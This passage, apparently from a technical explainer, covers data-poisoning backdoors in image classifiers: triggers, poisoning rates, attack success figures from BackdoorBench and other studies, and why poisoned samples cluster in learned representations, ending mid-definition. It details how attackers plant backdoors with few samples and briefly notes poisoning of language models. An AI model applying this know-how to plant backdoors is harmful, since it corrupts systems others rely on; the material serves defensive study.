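# Data-poisoning backdoors and their detection by clustering mislabelled training samples

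## Backdoors planted through training data, and how they are measured

A data-poisoning backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model by tampering with its training data. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Most research on these backdoors concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Many defences, including clustering, try to find the tampered examples in the training data.

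### What a classifier takes from its data

A classifier's training set consists of inputs, such as photographs of road signs, each paired with a label that names its class. The classifier is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers to reduce the loss, a single quantity that measures the mismatch between the network's predictions and the labels. Training does not check whether the labels are correct, so it fits the network to a stop sign labelled "speed limit" just as it does to a correctly labelled sign.

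The network turns an input into an answer through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a fixed non-linear function. The results are the layer's activations, $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$. The network learns the weights $w_i$ and the constants $b_i$ during training.

A representation is the vector of activations that the network computes for one input, usually at a late layer, and it is much smaller than the input. Much of the research on backdoors uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph consists of 3,072 pixel values. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) attacks and defends a network whose last layer before the output reduces these to 64 numbers. Early layers tend to respond to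 edges and patches of colour, and late layers to whatever helps tell the classes apart, so two photographs with hardly a pixel in common can have nearly the same representation. Representations are useful to a defender because mislabelled samples that share a trigger tend to form a group there, even when nothing in their raw pixels sets them apart.

### The stop sign with a sticker

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's *BadNets* (2017). They started with 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three broad classes (stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs), pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto pictures of stop signs, and labelled those pictures as speed limit signs. The network they trained on these images classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on signs without the square was 89.3%, against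 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. When they used a picture of a bomb or a flower instead of the square, the attack succeeded 94.2% and 93.7% of the time, respectively. They also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

In this example, the sticker is the trigger. "Stop sign" is the source class, the class the altered pictures really belong to, and "speed limit" is the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to assign. Each stickered picture with its false label is a poisoned sample, a term for any training example that an attacker has altered or mislabelled to change the trained model.

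Average accuracy barely changed, which masked a larger drop on genuine speed limit signs, the target class. Accuracy on those signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb.

### Sabotage, backdoors and honest mistakes

Three different problems put bad examples into a training set, and people often run them together.

Some attackers only want to make a model perform badly. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks maintained by the US standards institute NIST, calls this availability poisoning (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Early attacks in the 2000s targeted spam filters and systems that generate signatures for computer worms. The attacker trained the spam filter on junk mail full of long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. Such attacks are usually easy to notice because accuracy and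 other routine performance measures drop sharply.

A backdoor has the opposite profile. The attacker wants ordinary performance to stay where it was, so that the model passes its tests and goes into use. This defeats an older style of defence, which judges each training sample by whether the model does better or worse with it. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, point out why: the harm appears only on inputs with the trigger, and the defender has no such inputs to test on. (Vassilev and colleagues also list targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants wrong answers on a few chosen inputs and needs no trigger. It plays no part in what follows.)

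Labels can also be wrong by mistake. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged label that was checked. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this standard, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. It was 5.8% for ImageNet, a large and well-known photograph collection, and 0.54% for CIFAR-10.

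Honest labelling mistakes are hard to tell from poison because they are not random. People confuse tigers with cheetahs but hardly ever with CD players, so honest errors also run from one particular class into another, much as poison does. The number of wrong labels doesn't separate the two either. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, installed a working backdoor on CIFAR-10 with 250 mislabelled images, about 0.5% of the training set. Northcutt and colleagues found roughly the same rate of honest error in the CIFAR-10 test images. The comparison is loose, since one figure describes training data and the other test data, but it is enough to rule out counting wrong labels as a method of detection. Poisoned images do share a trigger, however, which honestly mislabelled images lack.

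### Dirty and clean labels

The stickered stop signs are dirty-label poison because their labels are false, which a person would notice by comparing each image with its label. Clean-label poison has labels that look correct. To plant the same backdoor this way, an attacker would add the sticker to images of real speed limit signs, usually with other, subtler changes to the image. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe clean-label attacks that create such images with small calculated perturbations or a generative model.

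Clean-label poison passes an inspection that would immediately expose a false label. Vassilev and colleagues note that it typically takes more poisoned samples to work, but they still regard it as the more realistic threat because many attackers can submit data without being able to choose its label. For example, a malware writer can upload files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software labels them.

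An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only labels, although dirty-label attacks usually add a visible trigger to the training images as well. Dey and Islam study FLIP, an attack of this label-only kind. With 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, the trained network classified 99.7% of triggered source-class images as the target class, even though the trigger appeared nowhere in the training set. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about three points.

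### What each side can do and know

Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker carries out the whole training process for the victim. In some of their experiments on handwritten digits, they used this control to change training settings, because the network would not otherwise fit the poisoned data. The attacker considered here can only alter some of the training data (inputs, labels or both) and has no control over the training procedure or the finished model. Chen and colleagues restated the stop-sign attack under these limits, with a malicious data curator, a dishonest crowd worker or a compromised data source as the attacker. Tran and colleagues add that the attacker may well know which network and training algorithm the victim will use.

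Such an attacker is plausible wherever training data comes from the open internet. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, earlier research showed that an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of an image collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired web domains that the collection still pointed to. That is 40,000 entries in a set of 400 million. The attacker also has to show the trigger to the trained model, which for road signs means putting a sticker on a sign.

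The defender has the complete training set, including the poisoned samples, and the trained model, and can read the model's representation of any sample. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class or the amount of poison. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tests detectors under these conditions. Dey and Islam set stricter conditions, in which the defender also has no trusted clean subset for comparison and no reason to suspect an attack. Not knowing the amount of poison is a problem because some detection methods, including that of Tran and colleagues, require an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples.

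### Scoring the attack and the detector

Two numbers describe how well an attack worked. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without a trigger, that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. If $f$ is the trained model, $T(x)$ the input $x$ with the trigger added and $t$ the target class, then

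$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t].$$

The attacker wants both to be high.

The second formula doesn't specify which inputs $x$ to count, and researchers choose differently. Dey and Islam use only test images from the source class, while Tamang uses every test image outside the target class. If images of the target class are included, as in Abbasi and colleagues' formula, even a clean model scores near 10% in a balanced ten-class problem, because it classifies the target class correctly. Even when those images are excluded, the rate can be above zero without a backdoor. When Dey and Islam trained on clean labels, the network classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer, but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, because it confuses dogs with cats anyway. An attack success rate of 6% is therefore a clear sign of a backdoor when trucks are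 classified as deer, but not when dogs are classified as cats.

A detector needs its own measures. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Even a low false positive rate can mean losing a lot of clean data. If 250 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a detector that catches all of them with a false positive rate of 1% will also flag about 500 clean images, so about two thirds of the images the defender discards will be clean.

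Many detectors give each sample a score and leave the user to choose the cut-off. AUROC measures how well such a score separates poisoned samples from clean ones without fixing a cut-off. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off changes. It equals the probability that a random poisoned sample scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

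AUROC overstates how well a detector finds poison when poisoned samples are rare. In one of Tamang's runs, on 4,708 chest X-rays of which 235 were poisoned, a detector reached an AUROC of 0.941, but the 235 images it ranked most suspicious included only 31.1% of the poisoned ones. An AUROC of 0.941 means that on average 5.9% of clean images score above a poisoned one. Here that is about 264 of the 4,473 clean images, more than the total number of poisoned images. A higher AUROC also doesn't guarantee a safer model. Dey and Islam removed the samples each detector flagged, retrained the network and measured the attack again. On dogs and cats, attack success was 2.6 times as high with the detector that had the higher AUROC as with its rival. Where attack success after retraining has been measured, it deserves more weight than the AUROC ranking.

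### Two ways to state the amount of poison

The poisoning rate $p$ is the fraction of the whole training set that is poisoned. The within-class share $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of samples with the target label that are poisoned. Papers report one or the other, sometimes without specifying which, and the two can differ by a factor of ten or far more.

The conversion is short. Suppose the target class held a share $q$ of the data before the attack, and the attacker takes samples from other classes, a share $p$ of the data, and relabels them into it. The target label now covers a share $q + p$, of which $p$ is poison. So

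$$\varepsilon = \frac{p}{q + p}.$$

In a balanced ten-class set such as CIFAR-10, $q$ is 10%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, poisoned samples make up about 9% of the target class. At 5% they make up a third of it, and at 10% they make up half. The table applies the formula to other class sizes.

| Share of the data in the target class before the attack ($q$) | $\varepsilon$ at $p$ = 0.5% | $\varepsilon$ at $p$ = 1% | $\varepsilon$ at $p$ = 5% | $\varepsilon$ at $p$ = 10% |
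|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.8% (the smaller class in Tamang's chest X-rays) | 1.9% | 3.7% | 16% | 28% |
| 10% (ten balanced classes) | 4.8% | 9.1% | 33% | 50% |
| 1% (a hundred balanced classes) | 33% | 50% | 83% | 91% |
| 0.1% (a thousand balanced classes) | 83% | 91% | 98% | 99% |

Tamang checked the formula against actual counts. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the target class of CIFAR-10 held 10,000 images, half of them poisoned. At the same rate, the target class of the chest X-rays held 471 poisoned images and 1,214 clean ones, so 28% were poisoned. The overall rate therefore doesn't show a difference that matters to a detector that examines one class at a time, which is that poisoned images are a minority of the target class in the X-rays but half of it in CIFAR-10.

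Some attackers add new samples and leave the originals in place. The clean samples in the target class then make up a slightly smaller share of the enlarged set, and the formula becomes $\varepsilon = p/(q(1-p)+p)$. For ten balanced classes and a rate of 10%, this gives 53% instead of 50%, a difference that rarely matters. Differences in the denominator cause more confusion. Tran and colleagues describe their 250 images as 5% of the chosen label, meaning 5% of the 5,000 clean images already there. The within-class share is 4.8%, and the poisoning rate is 0.5%.

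Whether the network learns the trigger depends on how much poison is in its training data, but whether a defender can pick out the poison in a class depends largely on what fraction of that class is poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two, in which cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of it than when the amount of poison is small and stealthy. Anyone who trains on data from strangers therefore needs to know whether some amount of poison is large enough to install a backdoor but too small to detect.

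## What extra poisoned samples do to accuracy and attack success

In most of the experiments below, extra poisoned samples raise attack success to nearly 100% while clean accuracy falls by less than three points. The trigger marks the falsely labelled images, so the network can learn to treat them separately. Adding labels that are wrong at random, by contrast, often lowers accuracy enough for a defender to notice.

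### Why a trigger protects ordinary inputs

If someone relabels some stop signs as speed limit signs without altering the pictures, the training set contains near-identical pictures with contradictory labels. The network can fit both labels only by memorising individual pictures. Each false label pulls the decision boundary, the surface where the network switches from one answer to the other, further into the region of stop signs, so the network misclassifies stop signs that were close to the old boundary.

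If every falsely labelled stop sign carries a yellow square, the false labels don't contradict the correct ones, because a plain stop sign and a stop sign with a square are different inputs. A large enough network can give each its own label.

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, set up a simple model of this. There are two classes, 0 and 1. The attacker picks each training sample with probability $p$, adds a fixed vector $\eta$ (the trigger) to it, and labels the result 0. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that an ordinary input $x$ belongs to class 1, and $g(x)$ the density of ordinary inputs at $x$, meaning how common such inputs are. In the poisoned data, the probability that $x$ carries the label 1 is then

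$$\pi_p(x)=\frac{(1-p)\,g(x)\,\pi(x)}{(1-p)\,g(x)+p\,g(x-\eta)}.$$

Without a trigger, $\eta = 0$ and the formula reduces to $(1-p)\,\pi(x)$. An ideal classifier predicts "1" when this probability exceeds one half. At $p$ = 20%, it predicts "1" only where $\pi(x)$ is above 0.625. The boundary moves into the source class, and inputs with $\pi(x)$ between 0.5 and 0.625 are no longer classified as "1". Predictions for clear-cut inputs don't change until $p$ approaches 50%.

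If the trigger never occurs naturally, $g(x-\eta)$ is zero at every ordinary input, so the factor $1-p$ cancels and $\pi_p(x) = \pi(x)$ for any amount of poison. At a triggered input, $g(x)$ is zero instead, so the label is always 0, as the attacker wants. Poisoning therefore reduces an ideal classifier's clean accuracy only when some ordinary inputs look like triggered ones.

The model also needs enough spare capacity to learn the extra rule. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define a "memorization capacity" that measures how vulnerable a learning problem is to a backdoor. They prove that some natural problems allow no successful backdoor. Linear models with more parameters than the task requires have a higher memorization capacity and are easier to attack.

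### False labels with and without a trigger

Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two kinds of false label. They used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two sets of small greyscale pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). In one condition, they gave a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label. In the other, they put a 3 × 3-pixel white square in the corner of the same proportion of images and labelled them all class 0. The table shows their results at 20%.

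| Data and classifier | Accuracy, clean training data | Accuracy, 20% random wrong labels | Accuracy, 20% backdoor poison | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.0% | 98.7% |
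| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 76.7% | 70.7% | 73.4% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 100% |

Random wrong labels lowered the accuracy of the two linear classifiers by five to seven points, and the backdoor lowered it by much less. The random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, lost less than a point in both cases, so steady accuracy doesn't rule out even random mislabelling.

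The two conditions differ in more than the trigger, because the random labels were spread over nine wrong classes while the backdoor labels were all for one class. With a single run and 2,000 test images, differences of about a point could also be due to chance. The support vector machine's loss of 3.3 points on clothing, the largest in any of the backdoor runs, is too large for that.

### Measurements from 0.1% to 10% poison

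The most systematic figures for a modern network come from BackdoorBench, which runs many attacks and defences under the same conditions. The *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives results for PreAct-ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Its BadNets attack puts a white 3 × 3 square in the corner of the image, and its Blended attack lays a faint cartoon picture over the whole image. The extended version of the study, *BackdoorBench* (2024), reports 93.65% accuracy for the same network trained on clean data.

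| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | BadNets: clean accuracy | BadNets: attack success | Blended: clean accuracy | Blended: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 93.61% | 1.2% | 93.80% | 56.1% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 93.76% | 50.1% | 93.68% | 93.3% |
| 1% | 500 | 93.14% | 74.7% | 93.76% | 94.9% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 92.64% | 88.7% | 93.67% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 91.32% | 95.0% | 93.47% | 99.9% |

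Adding poisoned samples raised attack success for both BadNets and Blended, with most of the gain coming below a 1% poisoning rate. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points with BadNets and 0.2 with Blended. At the highest rate, both attacks overwrite 5,000 clean images, so Blended's result shows that losing those images has little effect on accuracy. The rest of BadNets' loss probably comes from ordinary photographs with a bright corner that resembles its trigger.

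Adding poisoned samples also changes how often the network forgets them during training. Wu and colleagues counted "forgetting events", in which the network classifies a training image correctly after one pass through the data and incorrectly after the next. At poisoning rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, the network often forgot poisoned images more than clean ones. At 5% and 10%, it often forgot them less, which suggests that more poisoned examples make the association with the trigger more stable.

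Under clean-label attacks, which alter only images that already belong to the target class, clean accuracy drops suddenly instead of declining gradually. Wu and colleagues tested two such attacks. Clean accuracy was 93.3% and 93.6% at 5% poison, and 84.6% and 84.5% at 10%. At 10%, every training image in the target class is poisoned, so the network sees no unaltered examples of that class. If it then fails on every ordinary image of the class and does as well as before on the rest, its accuracy should be nine tenths of the 93.65% it reached without poisoning, or 84.3%. The same calculation for a vision transformer, which reached 96.56% without poisoning, predicts 86.9%, and the measured values were 86.9% and 87.0%. The attacker can avoid this drop by leaving some images in the target class unaltered.

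Adding poisoned samples to a text classifier's training data has the usual effect of raising attack success while barely changing clean accuracy. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), clean accuracy stayed around 90% on three datasets as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 10%. Attack success on film reviews was already close to 100% at a poisoning rate of 1% or 2%, but on hate speech it rose from zero to only about 60% over the whole range.

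Wu and colleagues measured a larger drop on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Accuracy was about 69.2% with 0.1% poison, against 72.3% for a clean model. This drop deserves less weight because the clean figure came from a public leaderboard, and that model may have been trained differently. Two very different triggers also gave almost the same accuracy, 69.21% and 69.24%, which suggests that the poison was not the main cause.

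### The "necessary poisoning ratio"

*Research on Impact of Backdoor Poisoning Ratio on Deep Learning Model* (2025) puts the best poisoning ratio for an attacker at 0.2 to 0.3, which it calls the "necessary poisoning ratio". This range gives high attack success without an excessive loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 73% to 71% as the ratio rose, while attack success climbed to about 81%.

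The two-point loss agrees with the other measurements, but the ratio is not a general minimum, since Blended reached 93% attack success with 0.5% poison, 40 to 60 times less. The accuracy of 73% also suggests a much weaker network than the one in BackdoorBench. The "necessary" ratio is best read as a compromise between two goals in one set-up. It would also be an odd choice for an attacker who wants to hide, because poisoned images would make up 67% to 75% of the target class if all the poison goes into that class and the ratio refers to the whole training set.

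### What the theory predicts about the trigger

Wang and colleagues extend their model to finite training sets. They measure error as risk, the average loss between the probability a model predicts and the correct one. Let $R$ be the model's risk on data with the same mixture of clean and poisoned samples as its training set. Let $h$ be the probability that an ordinary input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the average of its class, measured along the trigger's direction. (If the classes differ, $h$ is the larger value.) For losses such as squared error, and a trigger that is long enough, they prove that

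$$\text{clean risk} \le \frac{R + C h}{1-p}, \qquad \text{backdoor risk} \le \frac{R + C h}{p},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the loss. Backdoor risk is the error on triggered inputs when the target label counts as correct.

The poisoning rate $p$ affects one limit much more than the other. As $p$ rises from 1% to 10%, the factor $1/p$ falls from 100 to 10, while $1/(1-p)$ rises only from 1.01 to 1.11. This is consistent with the measurements, in which attack success improves quickly and clean accuracy barely changes. However, these are upper limits, and $R$ can also change with $p$. Wang and colleagues also prove lower limits, which show that some clean error is unavoidable where triggered and ordinary inputs overlap, and that this error grows with $p$.

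The term $h$ depends on the trigger. A longer trigger moves the poison further from ordinary data, which makes $h$ smaller and improves both limits. The best trigger points in the direction where ordinary inputs vary least. A trigger works, in the technical sense used here, if both risks stay within a constant factor of the clean model's risk as the training set grows, which allows some loss of accuracy. If the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution, the trigger's squared length has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training samples. If the inputs don't vary at all in some direction, such as a pixel that is black in every training image, any trigger in that direction works, however small.

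In a simulation with 100 points in two dimensions and 20% poison, clean and backdoor error both fell as the trigger got longer, and backdoor error was lowest when the trigger pointed along the direction of least variation. Wang and colleagues also varied the brightness of a small patch on real images, with 5% poison. On CIFAR-10, increasing the pixel value from 1 to 30 out of 255 raised clean accuracy from 82% to 93% and attack success from 51% to 99%. The direction of the effect agrees with the theory, but its size is suspicious. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy was only 82% with the faintest patch, whereas Khan and Abusager's logistic regression reached 87.7% with 5% random wrong labels. Something besides the faint trigger probably lowered the accuracy.

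BackdoorBench offers a more convincing test. Wu and colleagues held the poisoning rate at 10% and changed only the size of the white square:

| Width of the square in pixels | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.8% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 92.1% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.2% | 97.9% |

Many ordinary photographs have a white pixel in the corner, but far fewer have a 5 × 5 white square. Changing the square's width shifted clean accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly twice as much as using 100 times more poison with the 3 × 3 square.

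### The smallest amount that installs a backdoor

The theory gives no minimum share of poisoned samples for a successful attack. Its guarantees apply when $p$ stays above some fixed positive value, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attack can succeed as $p$ shrinks towards zero. They suspect that the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm. Experiments support this, since the minimum share varies enormously between them.

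Chen and colleagues installed a backdoor in their traffic-sign network, trained on the LISA dataset, when 15% of the target class was poisoned, but failed at 10% or less. Tran and colleagues usually needed far less poison on CIFAR-10. They tried 18 combinations of source class, target class and trigger on one network. With 250 poisoned images, or 4.8% of the target class, 12 of the 18 reached at least 90% attack success. The weakest result was 74% with 250 images and 89.8% with 500. On VGG, an older type of network, 250 images were often too few.

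The effect of a given number of poisoned images also depends on which classes they come from. In BackdoorBench, 250 BadNets images produced an attack success rate of only 50%, but the trigger was meant to work on images from every class except the target. Tran and colleagues took all 250 of their images from one source class and tested the trigger only on that class, which is an easier task.

A well-chosen trigger lowers the minimum number of poisoned samples much further. *WPDA* (2024), an attack that hides its trigger in an image's frequency components, reached 98% success on CIFAR-10 with two poisoned images out of 50,000. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single sample can be enough for both kinds of model if it is strong enough. In some experiments, that sample caused a modest drop in accuracy. When every clean sample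 was zero in the trigger's direction, the poisoned linear model behaved exactly like the clean one on ordinary data, as expected from the formula for $\pi_p$.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) raised the poisoned share of the target class from 10% to 50% for two clean-label attacks, which had reached only 48% and 2% success at the lower share. Clean-label attacks poison images that are correctly labelled, so the network can learn the label from the image's real content and relies less on the trigger.

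*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) finds that a backdoor's success depends on the fraction of poisoned samples, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model. It also finds settings where a model is accurate on clean data and still resists the backdoor. For language models, the number of poisoned samples may matter more than their share of the training data, as the title of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) indicates. A defender therefore can't assume that a backdoor needs a certain percentage of poison to work, and the LISA result doesn't carry over to other data.

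### A figure that looks like a collapse in accuracy

A table published by Chen and colleagues seems to contradict this, because it could easily be read as showing that heavy poisoning ruined a digit classifier. They trained the classifier on data that was 33% poisoned and then repaired it. Its test error for every digit was between 31% and 35% before the repair and at most 1.6% afterwards.

However, the table's caption describes the error as measured "across poison and clean data". A triggered image that the network assigns to the target class counts as an error there, although it is a success for the attacker. If a share $s$ of the test images carries the trigger, then

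$$\text{total error} = (1-s)\times\text{clean error} + s\times\text{attack success rate}.$$

If a third of the test images carried the trigger, as in training, and the backdoor always worked, a network that made no errors on clean images would have a total error of 33.3%. The average over the ten digits in the table is also 33.3%. A 10% error rate on clean images would have raised the total to 40%. The figures therefore fit a network that classified clean images almost perfectly, so the repair removed the backdoor but had little clean accuracy to restore.

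### Accuracy as a warning sign

To detect poisoning from a drop in accuracy, a defender needs to know what the same network would have scored if trained on clean data, but usually has only the one possibly poisoned model. Small losses would be hard to see even with a clean model for comparison. With 10,000 test images and accuracy near 94%, the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points, and differences between training runs add to that. BadNets with 250 poisoned images scored 0.1 points above the clean network. Tran and colleagues' networks had overlapping accuracies before and after they removed the poison, all between 92.2% and 93.3%.

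Checking accuracy separately for each class helps somewhat, because the damage can be concentrated in the target class, as it was with Gu and colleagues' yellow square. This check would clearly reveal a clean-label attack that poisoned every training sample in its target class. But a class with low accuracy could just be hard to classify, and the defender still needs a trusted test set and some idea of the normal accuracy.

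Accuracy also drops least for some of the most effective attacks. At 10% poison, the single white pixel lowered accuracy by 4.8 points and worked on 65% of triggered images, while the 5 × 5 square lowered it by 0.4 points and worked on 98%. A trigger that the network can easily tell apart from ordinary data barely lowers accuracy, so a defender who screens models by accuracy is more likely to catch an unreliable attack than a reliable one.

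## Why mislabelled samples with a shared trigger group together

A trigger that hides poison from accuracy checks may still give it away inside the network. Many detection methods assume latent separability, meaning that the poisoned and clean samples of one class occupy different regions of the representation space. The usual argument for this assumption has four steps:

1. The network gives poisoned and clean samples of the target class the same answer for different reasons. It recognises a real speed limit sign by the features of speed limit signs, and a poisoned one by the features of a stop sign plus a sticker.
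2. The network must still tell ordinary stop signs from ordinary speed limit signs, so it keeps the features of the two classes distinct.
3. Training strengthens the network's response to the sticker, because the sticker predicts the label so well.
4. In a late layer, the poisoned samples therefore form a group of their own, apart from the clean samples with the same label.

### Source features and the trigger

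Chen and colleagues proposed the first two steps and published a plot that supports them. They merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s that carried a trigger. Then they plotted the last hidden layer's activations for this class alongside those for clean 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned digits lay together, close to the clean digits of their source classes, so their activations still reflected the original digits. The plot shows only one small network in three dimensions, and "close" is a judgement by eye.

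They also removed the suspicious images and trained a new network on the rest. For each of the target digits 0 to 5, the new network assigned 90% to 98% of the removed poisoned images to their source class. The poisoned images therefore still contain the source features, although this test doesn't show how the original, backdoored network represented them.

The second step follows almost directly from the attacker's aims, because a network that stopped distinguishing stop signs from speed limit signs would misclassify ordinary stop signs and fail its tests. But the network could distinguish the two in clean images and still ignore the stop sign whenever a sticker is present.

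Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, found that the trigger outweighs much of the rest of the image. They put a box-shaped trigger on 200 traffic signs from one source class and labelled them as the target class. These 200 images made up 0.5% of the training set. The trained network assigned 99.6% of triggered signs from the source class to the target class. It did the same with 98.7% of triggered random images, even though these belonged to no class.

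The rest of the image still matters. Across all classes, the network assigned only 54.6% of triggered signs to the target. This rose to just 67.1% with ten times as many poisoned images from the same source class, but reached 95.8% with 2,000 poisoned images from ten classes. The network apparently learns a response to the trigger that is strong enough to override the rest of the image for signs from the poisoned source classes, but not always for signs from other classes.

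Tang and colleagues also plotted the representations of poisoned signs from two source classes. In the backdoored network, the two sets partly overlapped but stayed apart from the clean signs of the target class. The poisoned signs can therefore fairly be described as combining source features with the trigger, but the proportions vary, and the trigger can account for most of the difference from clean target signs. Detection doesn't depend on which dominates, as long as the combined representation differs from that of a clean target image.

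### How far the trigger must move an image

*Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (Wang, Karami and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof, for a linear classifier, of why a small sticker must have a large effect on the network. The last layer of a deep network is usually also linear, so the same steps work there.

Let $r(x)$ be the representation of input $x$. The last layer gives each class $c$ a score, $w_c \cdot r(x) + b_c$, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it classifies a clean image $x$ from the source class $s$ correctly, with a lead of at least $\tau$ over the target class $t$. Suppose it also assigns the triggered version $T(x)$ to the target class with a lead of at least $\tau$. Then

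$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot r(x) + b_s - b_t \ge \tau,$$

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot r(T(x)) + b_t - b_s \ge \tau.$$

Adding the two lines cancels the constants and leaves

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot\big(r(T(x)) - r(x)\big) \ge 2\tau.$$

The trigger has to cancel the source class's lead and then put the target class ahead. It must therefore shift the representation by at least $2\tau/\lVert w_t - w_s\rVert$, however few pixels it changes. Wang, Karami and colleagues take this as a sign that the network associates the trigger with the target class more strongly than it associates ordinary features with their own class. The inference is loose, as they acknowledge, because $\tau$ is only the smallest lead, and the network may well classify most clean images with a lead of more than $2\tau$.

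This result also falls short of proving the conclusion in step four. The proof guarantees some distance between a poisoned image and its clean original, which lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, but not between the poisoned image and the clean images of the target class, which lie on the same side. Some distance there is still likely, because once the network confidently labels a poisoned stop sign "speed limit", making its remaining features match those of real speed limit signs would hardly reduce the loss.

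Training often separates the representations of poisoned images from those of clean ones, but this depends on the trigger and the network, and some attackers deliberately prevent it. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a poisoned image's representation as the clean representation plus a shift caused by the trigger. They plotted poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images for several backdoored networks, and with the Blended attack, the two separated in a ResNet-18 network but not in GoogLeNet.

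### Is the trigger learned first?

Tran and colleagues' intuition for the third step is that the trigger alone is a strong clue to the label, so training favours representations that amplify it. If so, the network should learn the poisoned samples quickly.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested this with nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each at a poisoning rate of 10%. In all nine, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. In six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes. This loss also tended to fall faster in the more successful attacks. Li and colleagues note that some poisoned images still had a high loss.

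Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in BackdoorBench for Blended and for SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to the image. Higher poisoning rates and stronger triggers made the loss on poisoned images fall faster. The exception was BadNets, which adds a small white square. Models sometimes learned its poisoned images more slowly than clean ones, although the backdoor worked well in the end.

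They suspect augmentation, the random alteration of training images, which can damage such a small patch. Li and colleagues trained without augmentation and their network learned BadNets poison quickly, which fits this explanation. But they also used a different network, so the comparison doesn't confirm it.

Slow learning doesn't seem to prevent a group from forming. When Wang, Karami and colleagues removed the samples that clustering had flagged and retrained, the success rate of a BadNets attack fell from 98.4% to 3.2%. Clustering could hardly have achieved this if the poisoned images had been mixed in with the clean ones. This is only indirect evidence, because they didn't report how quickly their network learned the poisoned images.

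Wu and colleagues also measured whether poisoned samples push the network's weights in similar directions. During training, each sample has a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight to reduce the loss on that sample. For one weight, let $g$ be its gradient on a randomly chosen sample. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio is

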